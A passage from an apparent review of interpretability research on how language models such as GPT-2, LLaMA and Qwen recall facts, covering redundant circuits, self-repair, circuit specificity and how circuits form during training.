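Anyone who speaks of "the circuit" for a fact assumes that the model has only one, that it uses the same one on different prompts, and that this circuit does little else. These assumptions are independent. For example, a model might have two ways of recalling that French is the official language of France, and might use both for every other country too. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly in models larger than GPT-2 medium. Some tests of the first assumption used individual facts, while tests of the other two used whole tasks.

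### Two routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They tested each model on 2,000 facts that it completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. They studied whole layers rather than edges. For example, they asked which layers have to process the tokens of "Angela Merkel" before the model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

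They used two operations:

- **Lock** copies the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers. Those layers can still read the vectors but no longer change them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the point where it has processed the name enough.
- **Isolate** tests whether a chosen set of layers can do this processing. The researchers also run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". The chosen layers pass Merkel's vectors directly from one to the next. The layers they skip get Gates's vectors instead, so anything those layers send to later tokens favours "English".

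The search starts from the embedding and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In Hochman and colleagues' illustration, locking shows that the model doesn't need to process Merkel's name after layer 9. The model still answers "German" when Merkel's embedding is sent straight into layer 4, but answers "English" when it is sent into layer 5. The search therefore jumps from the embedding to layer 4, and then from layer 4 to layer 8.

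To find a second path, they repeated the search without requiring it to end by the layer that locking had identified. They also tried hybrids, which join the beginning of a fact's main path to the end of its alternative.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer, main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length, main path (with embedding) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
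| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length, alternative path (with embedding) | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Facts with at least one working hybrid | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The true number of working paths is probably higher, because the search is greedy and tries only two end points.

It is less clear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths. In LLaMA, they skip about six and a half layers on average, so some layers receive vectors that have had much less processing than in a normal run. The test shows what the weights can do with such vectors. Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the deeper layers help process the subject in a normal run, or whether these paths are "degenerate remnants of the training process".

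The location of the alternative paths also depends on the test. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's latest vectors instead of Gates's, the average end of LLaMA's alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73, while the main paths hardly changed.

Even the main path does not always pass the fact along at a single point. The researchers gave the later layers the subject's finished vectors but gave all the earlier layers the other person's. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens must also have needed information from the name's vectors at earlier layers.

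### Circuits with hardly any edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for alternative sets of edges in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They extended DiscoGP, the method that learns which edges to keep, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

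Across twenty circuits for the same task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit but only 11 appeared in all of them, so repeated searches did not converge on a common set of edges. On eight other tests of grammar and Python documentation, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Some of this variety comes from a loose definition of success. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find indirect-object circuits that matched the full model's whole output, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when they rewarded only the right answer. Yao and colleagues scored their edges by the log-probability of the right answer, which is closer to the looser definition, so their circuits may be among the less reproducible.

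There is also a general reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that ten edges each add 1 to the logit of "French", and that "French" must gain at least 4 to rank first. Any four of the ten edges are then enough, which gives 210 possible sets, and some pairs of these sets share no edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming that the contributions roughly add up and that the right answer has some margin over the other answers. If models recall facts by adding many weak contributions, as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, the argument should apply to facts as well.

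The smallest circuit found has three edges. They run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, which make the right name less likely in the full model. With only the three edges, its query and key get no input, so it must attend equally to every token. It could then help by lowering each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this would lower the score of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

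If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer by a shortcut that has little to do with how GPT-2 normally finds it. The full model does not need any one of the three edges, since removing each one separately left accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Ablating one component can change how much the others contribute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They distinguished two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

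For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

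Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the models tested, repair was common for heads in later layers, but usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution.

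A component may be important even if ablating it has little effect, because later components can compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. A pruning search can discard an edge for this reason, much as it discards one of two interchangeable edges. But compensation doesn't always mean that the model has a second way to find the answer.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually lowers the number that layer normalisation divides by, which enlarges everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this divisor fell every time the head's output was replaced with zeros, and about 91% of the time when it was replaced with values from other text. Yao and colleagues set edges to zero, so their circuits may be particularly prone to this effect.

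Another explanation is that some components always cancel part of what others add. Suppose that a head adds 4 to the logit of "French", and a later MLP reads the head's output and subtracts half as much. Together they add 2. If researchers remove the head, the MLP no longer subtracts 2, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. This looks like repair, although the MLP follows the same rule as before.

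Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation on true-or-false questions about facts, using four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then gradually changed the neurons' signal from its normal value, through a neutral one, to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how later components responded.

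The responses changed almost linearly with the signal's strength, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, and then respond. Lines fitted at three strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation at strengths in between. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the signal even in a normal run. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had described some heads as backups.

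They studied mainly one kind of question and chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so it is too early to conclude that all self-repair works this way. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is far higher, but it is for different components and a different task.

The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues report are harder to explain as only the removal of something that opposed the answer, because they have to supply information about Merkel while the skipped layers supply information about Gates. This is fairly strong evidence that the weights contain more than one usable route to a fact, even if the model normally relies on only one.

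### Stability across prompts

A circuit that describes how a model does a task should involve mostly the same components on each prompt. Li and Subramani tested this in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters each. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, copying a colour, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's heads and MLPs and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They defined reuse as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If 27 of the 30 components in a prompt's circuit are in the task's circuit, that prompt's share is 90%. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the components.

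| Measure | Method | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse across prompts | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Whole heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, while individual neurons mostly do not. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse features recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

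None of these tasks involves recalling a single fact. Two wordings of a question about France have the same answer, but two addition problems have different answers, so the low reuse of neurons across addition problems doesn't show that a fact's neurons change with its wording. Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons did recur across wordings of one fact, although the search selected for neurons that did so.

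### Specificity to the task

The specificity gap in the table is the fall in a task's accuracy when Li and Subramani ablate its own circuit, minus the average fall when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits in turn. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without another task's circuit, the gap is 1 point.

For circuits of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG, removing the circuit for an unrelated task did about as much harm as removing the task's own circuit, with an average gap of 0.7 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, except on indirect objects, where removing the task's own circuit left accuracy unchanged.

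The main reason is that the coarser circuits share many MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. This makes the high reuse less impressive, because a component that the model needs for nearly everything will recur on every prompt.

For most tasks, ablating only the components not shared with another task's circuit still hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, whose unshared components accounted for 95% of its own accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

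The circuits that Li and Subramani compared also depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in either one. EAP-IG and relevance patching produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

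These results are about sets of whole components, but two circuits can contain the same MLPs and still connect them differently.

Rai and colleagues found clear differences between tasks when they used circuits made of edges. They kept the top 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B for arithmetic, and separately for prompts containing a description of which object is in which box and a question about one of the boxes. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic.

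This is compatible with Li and Subramani's results, because the two studies test different properties. Arithmetic and the box task may need the same MLPs, so removing them would hurt performance on both. Each task may also need edges that the other's circuit lacks, so neither circuit could do the other's task alone.

A circuit for one fact must be more specific than a circuit for a task. The better a circuit for a whole relation, such as countries and their languages, works on new countries, the less specific it is to France. To test whether a circuit is specific to France's language, researchers would have to remove it and ask the model for France's language, France's capital and Japan's language. They would also have to run the circuit by itself on the same three questions. The published tests of the circuits in GPT-2 include neither experiment.

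### What a circuit from mixed prompts represents

A circuit can work on a whole set of prompts even if the model handles them in different ways. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit on an equal mix of arithmetic and box prompts. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as the arithmetic circuit, and 0.70 on the boxes, slightly better than the box circuit.

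The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the arithmetic and box circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Its high faithfulness did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants that changed the wording, the complexity or the kind of word involved, such as indirect-object prompts with three people instead of two. For each of 136 pairs, counted across three models, they tested whether the circuit for one variant worked about as well on the other as that variant's own circuit:

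- In 43 pairs, both circuits transferred.
- In 86 pairs, only one of them did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

Transfer may be one-way because one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or because the two only partly overlap. In one of the clearest examples, a circuit in Qwen2.5 7B for naming the object in the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

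The circuits for whole relations could contain similar mixtures, so one circuit for countries and languages need not mean one mechanism. For example, though nobody has tested this, GPT-2 might get from "France" to "French" partly because the words look alike, which would not help it get from "Brazil" to "Portuguese". A circuit found using both countries could keep the edges for both methods, and a high average score would not show this.

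Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the method mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than a random division. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as untested hypotheses about mechanisms.

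### Changing the model to make its circuits smaller

Another response is to train models to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

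They then pruned the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

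Researchers can use a circuit this small to predict how a model will handle new prompts. In one of the models, the circuit for nested brackets estimates depth by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this signal. The complete model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary models, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach equal ability. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a replication of the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the models compute. Studying a newly trained sparse model also does not show how GPT-2 recalls "French". Gao and colleagues have begun to link sparse models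 to existing dense ones, but describe those results as preliminary.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model instead. The method keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable ones, called a low-rank adapter. It then repeats these steps:

1. Score the remaining edges and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train the adapter until the output through the remaining edges resembles the original model's.
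3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five percentage points and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The experiments covered four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit found with the adapter was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

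In 19 runs, the circuit had so few edges that Senthil Kumar could test every subset, which is impractical for larger circuits. In 11 of these runs, no smaller subset worked. This proves that the circuit had no unnecessary edges, but another circuit of the same size might also work. Results from three random seeds measure how stable the circuit is, and they don't show that it is unique either.

The condensed circuit describes the adapted model, which gave the same answer as the original on 96.5% of test prompts in the median run. Its edges were usually among those that EAP-IG had ranked highly in the original. But the edge count doesn't include the adapter's computation, and perplexity on unseen text rose by 9%. None of the four tasks tested recall of a fact about a named subject, and the largest model had four billion parameters. A condensed circuit for "French" would mainly show how few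 connections GPT-2 needs to produce that answer after some retraining.

### What a circuit can show without being unique

The defence of knowledge circuits is that a set of edges can be informative even if other sets would also work. If certain edges are enough to produce "French", they are still enough after somebody finds a second set. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this view, although their results are among the strongest against uniqueness. They regard the circuits found by existing methods as meaningful and causally relevant, but see each as one of many possible realisations of the task.

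Shared components need not be a defect either. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general mechanisms that they reuse across many tasks, which would be worth studying for their own sake. For example, a head that moves information about countries would be interesting to find even if the model used it for fifty different relations.

This defence works only if the circuit plays some part in the model's normal operation. The three-edge circuit for indirect objects is sufficient in most cases, but it probably gets its answers by a shortcut. A knowledge circuit could also be using a shortcut, even if it scores highly with all other edges set to zero. It would be better evidence if the circuit predicted what the whole model does on new prompts, including its mistakes. Senthil Kumar tested this for condensed circuits, which predicted the original model's errors better than ordinary circuits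 with the same number of edges in 10 of the 11 cases that could be compared.

The table applies these results to a circuit for "The official language of France is French".

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| These edges are enough to produce "French" | Yes, for the replacement values and prompts on which the circuit passed |
| Ablating this head in the full model makes other languages more likely | Yes, although its normal contribution may be larger than the measured effect |
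| The model normally produces "French" through these edges | Only with evidence from normal runs |
| Edges outside the circuit play no part in recalling the fact | No |
| The model recalls every country's language by the same mechanism | Not on the strength of a high average score |
| The circuit is specific to France | No for a circuit that also works on other countries, and untested for one found on France alone |

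## Explaining wrong answers, prompt examples and new learning

If a model really uses its knowledge circuits, they should help explain more than its right answers. Yao and colleagues looked at wrong answers, prompts that contain a solved example, and facts asked in reverse. Ou and colleagues later tracked circuits while models learned new facts.

### The currency of Malaysia

Yao and colleagues' main example of a wrong answer is the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called". The model should continue with "Ringgit" but ranks "Malaysian" higher. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, both words rose through the early and middle layers. Then a mover head, L15H10, brought "Malaysian" to the last token, and "Malaysian" moved ahead of "Ringgit". "Ringgit" rose again in layers 20 to 22 but stayed behind "Malaysian".

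They hypothesize that two circuits may compete in such cases. In the errors they examined, the circuit either lacked an effective mover head or had one that selected the wrong information. This description could fit almost any error, because they regard mover heads as the components that bring the answer to the end of the prompt.

The example is also ambiguous because the currency's full name is the Malaysian ringgit, so "Malaysian" could be the first word of a correct answer. Letting the model write a few more tokens could show whether it is.

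To show that L15H10 causes the error, researchers would have to remove its output and see whether the model then answers "Ringgit". They would also have to check what the head does for currencies that the model gets right. If it promotes "Japanese" just as strongly when the model correctly answers "yen", it does not explain the error on Malaysia. A circuit search that scores edges only by their effect on "Ringgit" deletes edges that support "Malaysian", which are part of the cause. It would be better to score edges by their effect on the logit of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, and to keep those with large effects in either direction.

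### Larger studies of factual errors

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied errors on a much larger scale, using about 80,000 factual prompts. They decoded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they called the mistake an enrichment error, meaning the model had not retrieved enough about the subject. If the right answer did reach the top 1% but the model still gave a different one, they called the mistake an extraction error.

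| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The Malaysia case looks like an extraction error. But only a minority of GPT-J's errors are of this kind, so an account based on mover heads would not explain most of that model's mistakes.

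They also intervened on the model with a variant of causal tracing. They kept only noise that made the model favour the right answer, then restored one original output at a time to see whether the error returned. Early MLP outputs at the subject mattered most for enrichment errors, and upper-layer attention outputs at the end of the prompt mattered most for extraction errors. The main weakness is that noise adds no information about the subject, so a noisy run that happens to favour the right answer may not resemble normal recall. The 1% limit is also lenient, since it allows 320 tokens in Llama-2.

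Yu, Cao and colleagues then trained the models to favour the right answer in these MLP and attention outputs. On reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had originally got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model still correctly answered 95.5% of the questions it had originally got right, compared with 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training these components is evidently useful, but as with ROME's edits, a successful change to them is weak evidence that the problem started there.

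Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided errors differently. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They classed an error as "associated" with the subject if the shift was larger than for the average right answer. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned to link him with that city. Associated errors made up 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) in Llama 3 8B and 14% of those in Mistral 7B.

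They next damaged the vectors at the subject and at the last token, one layer at a time. Associated errors and right answers depended on much the same layers, while other errors depended on the subject far less. So a model can produce a false answer by the same route as a true one, and a normal-looking circuit does not guarantee that the answer is right. In Llama, methods for detecting errors from a model's internal vectors were also much worse at detecting associated errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other errors.

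"Malaysian" presumably comes from the subject, which would make it an associated error. The 16% figure probably understates how common these errors are, because many right answers must also fall below the average used as the cut-off. Associated errors make up more of the total for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors.

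The two studies' findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Yu, Cao and colleagues asked whether the right answer was available, and found mostly extraction errors in two models. Cheang and colleagues asked whether the wrong answer came from the subject, and found few associated errors. A general account would have to answer both questions. It should predict which component failed in errors that weren't used to develop it. Changing that component should then correct the answer without harming the model's recall of similar facts it already gets right.

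### Examples in the prompt

A model often answers a question correctly after seeing a similar one solved, even if it got the question wrong without the example. Yao and colleagues compared the circuits for such questions with and without a solved example like "The comparative form of small is smaller". With the example, the circuits included several new attention heads. These heads attended mainly to the example and behaved like induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

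The researchers then ablated the new heads and, for comparison, randomly chosen ones. The figures appear to be the probability of the right answer, in percent.

| Relation | Nothing ablated | New heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Word and sentiment | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Substance and phase of matter | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
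| Occupation and gender | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
| Person and occupation | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

Ablating the new heads cut the original figure by 32% to 48%, far more than ablating random heads did. This is better evidence than the Malaysia case because it comes from an intervention and holds for five relations. But random heads, like random circuits, are an easy baseline to beat, since most of them probably do little on a given prompt. Heads from the original circuit would be a harder comparison. Researchers could also ablate the new heads when the prompt has no example, which should not hurt performance if the heads only process the example.

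It is also unclear what the heads contribute. An example with "small" and "smaller" demonstrates a rule that the model can apply to "tall". An example about one person's occupation can't reveal another's, so the fact must already be in the weights, and the example can only show what kind of answer to give. A circuit for recalling a fact is different from a circuit for recognising the task, though the same heads might do both. One could separate them with an example that has the right form but a wrong answer, such as "The comparative form of small is smallest".

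### Facts in reverse

Models often learn a fact in one direction only. A model may correctly name the person behind a superhero's mask but fail to name the superhero when given the person. This is called the reversal curse. Yao and colleagues compared the circuits for the two directions of this relation. They found that the circuits shared about 70% of their nodes and had the same active mover heads, and they suggest that the model may store the related information in one place.

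This does not explain the reversal curse, because the experiment used only facts that the model got right in both directions and so included no failures. The sample must also have been small, since GPT-2 medium has the right person among its top ten tokens for only 28 of the dataset's 100 superheroes.

The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how large the circuits are. Yao and colleagues divide the number of shared nodes by the number of nodes in one of the circuits. If the other circuit contained 70% of the model's nodes, choosing those nodes at random would give about the same figure. Circuits can be this large: the DiscoGP circuits for facts reached 81% of the nodes in GPT-2 small.

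Even a complete overlap would not answer the question. An MLP might add "Clark Kent" to the stream when it receives "Superman" but have no key that responds to "Clark Kent". The model would then recall the fact in only one direction, although both circuits include that MLP. To study the failure, researchers would need facts that the model recalls in only one direction. They could then transplant outputs from a successful reverse prompt and see which ones restore the answer.

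### Following a circuit through training

The circuits described so far come from models that had finished learning. Ou and colleagues instead looked for circuits at many points while they trained models further on short biographies of 50,000 people, each given a random birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. The text had 133,408 biographies and about 10 million tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 27 times. The researchers varied the wording by choosing from 50 templates for each attribute.

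A fifth of the people had the names of real celebrities from Wikipedia but invented details. The rest had invented names. Ou and colleagues call the first group "relevant new knowledge", because the names had probably appeared in the models' earlier training data, and the second "completely new knowledge".

The researchers trained GPT-2 small for 25 epochs (passes through the text), GPT-2 medium for 15, TinyLLaMA for 10 and Microsoft's Phi-1.5 for 7. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG with a fixed number of edges to find circuits for city, field of study and employer. The score was the logit difference between the person's own attribute and another person's. They then tested the circuits on other people from the same biographies.

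The circuits' Hit@10 rose during training until it levelled off. It was consistently higher for celebrities than for invented people, and the whole models showed the same difference. Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn more efficiently when new facts relate to something they already know. Another possible explanation is that the celebrities are easier to tell apart, because the invented names were built from shared lists of first, middle and last names, and many invented people therefore have parts of their names in common. A fairer comparison would give the invented people equally distinctive names.

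Facts about people who appeared more often also got better results. In GPT-2 small and medium, a circuit found on people who appeared once did about as well on frequent people as a circuit found on the frequent people themselves. Circuits found on frequent people still did poorly on rare ones. The connections seem similar, and the difference in results comes from how well the model has learned each person.

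### Circuit entropy

To measure how strongly a circuit depends on a few edges, Ou and colleagues turn the edge scores S(e) into shares and calculate the entropy:

P(e) = |S(e)| / the sum of |S| over all edges in the circuit

H = −the sum of P(e) · log P(e)

Entropy is highest when all edges have equal scores and falls as the scores become concentrated. For a circuit with four edges, using natural logarithms:

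| Scores | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% each | 1.39 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.33 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 |

The last value is −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of edges, so entropies are directly comparable only between circuits of the same size. The entropies of GPT-2 small's 8,000-edge circuits and Phi-1.5's 50,000-edge circuits are therefore not directly comparable.

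In all four models, the entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The change came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the other two. At about the same time, the circuits began converging more slowly on the final circuit. Ou and colleagues measured this convergence by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

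They interpret the change as a shift between two phases. In the formation phase, the model assembles the important connections. In the optimisation phase, the connections stay mostly the same and the components become better at using them.

### Deep layers first

In GPT-2 small and medium, the circuits had almost no mover heads at the start. During the formation phase, mover heads appeared in the middle and later layers, while relation heads became rarer there. Both levelled off after the shift. The circuits also kept fewer of the edges leaving early layers and more of those leaving later layers.

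Ou and colleagues call this a deep-to-shallow pattern. They think later layers first learn to extract an attribute from a person's name, and early layers then add more information about each person. The evidence for the second step is indirect. Performance kept rising after the connections had settled, and when the researchers decoded the residual stream, the right answer began to show up in the middle layers.

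Their most direct experiment, in GPT-2 small, separated the effect of the connections from that of the weights. They took the edge sets from four checkpoints (the first, one just before the shift, one just after it, and the last) and ran each set at every stage of training. All four sets improved only after the formation phase, and the two later sets eventually did 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. If the earlier sets had a Hit@10 of 0.50, for example, the later ones would have 0.77. The choice of edges therefore matters, but the weights do too, because even the first checkpoint's edges became more useful as training went on.

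### Whether the mechanism changed or only the scores

Several of these patterns could appear without the model changing how it recalls facts. In the entropy table, the first edge grows from 1 to 7 while the other three stay the same. The entropy falls by a third, but the circuit has the same four edges. The model may only be using an existing route more strongly.

Noise makes this more likely. Before training, a model has no reason to prefer an invented person's employer to anyone else's, so most edges have little real effect on the score. The 20,000 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium would then be partly a matter of chance. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of only 4.5%. As the model learns, real effects rise above the noise, and the selected edges become more like the final ones. (The similarity has to end at 100%, because the last comparison is between the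 final circuit and itself.)

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for tasks such as identifying indirect objects through the original training of Pythia models. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where a model does a task badly, are generally not meaningful. They found that individual attention heads could change roles while the model's overall method stayed the same.

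The circuit found for a task can depend on the prompts used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts for a task, reran EAP and EAP-IG on the same model, and got substantially different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes an alternative method, CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's. It also reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits.

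Head labels can change for a similar reason. Ou and colleagues label heads by the same ten-to-one ratio as Chughtai and colleagues, comparing how much the subject and the relation words add to the right answer's logit. Suppose the relation words add 0.2 throughout training. Early on, the person's name adds 0.01, so the head is a relation head. If early MLPs then learn the person's employer, the name might add 2.5, and the head would become a mover head even if it attended to the same words all along. In that case the early layers would have changed first, the opposite of the deep-to-shallow order.

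The flattening curves don't require two phases either, since a quantity that covers a third of the remaining distance to its final value in every epoch also changes quickly at first and slowly later.

The experiment with fixed edge sets partly answers this objection because it measures performance, not scores. But the earlier sets may do worse simply because EAP-IG could not yet identify the useful edges. To find out, researchers could resample the prompts at each checkpoint to see whether circuits from different checkpoints differ more than circuits from the same one. They could also continue training on text with no new biographies. If the entropy fell in the same way, the fall would have little to do with learning facts.

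### Interventions on learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that attention develops first. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch, also on invented biographies. It first learned which cities and employers were common. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals.

The researchers suspected that the model was learning during this plateau to attend to people's names. Until it does, training cannot easily link a wrong answer about an employer to the person in question. To test this, they trained new models with attention patterns from different stages of an earlier model's training in place of their own. The plateau disappeared when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model,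 because they favoured the words for the type of attribute over the name.

This experiment is more convincing than the entropy curves because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect on learning. It supports the order that Ou and colleagues propose, in which attention develops before facts are stored. But their models had already learned to recall facts from ordinary text, so they may not have needed to develop attention in the same way.

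Training a model on new facts can also make it forget old ones. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a second set of biographies, more than 60% of the edges changed in the circuits for the first set, though mixing in some of the original text reduced the forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that training on new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of the old ones. Attention patterns in their model hardly changed, and a simple MLP with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting, so they attribute the loss mainly to the MLPs. A large change in a circuit's edges therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attention has been reorganised.

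*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports, by contrast, that learning new facts changed how much a model attended to people's names and led to more factual errors. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors. The findings on attention may differ because Zucchet and colleagues used biographies of the same form in both stages, so the old attention patterns still worked.

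Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, used knowledge circuits to study errors that arise during training. They trained Pythia models on groups of prompts that differed in one token. In each group, between 5 and 100 prompts had a common answer and one had a rare answer. Early in training, the models often gave the common answer to almost every prompt, including the one with the rare answer, and they learned the exceptions later. Heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuits as the errors declined, and some of these heads disappeared when the errors increased.

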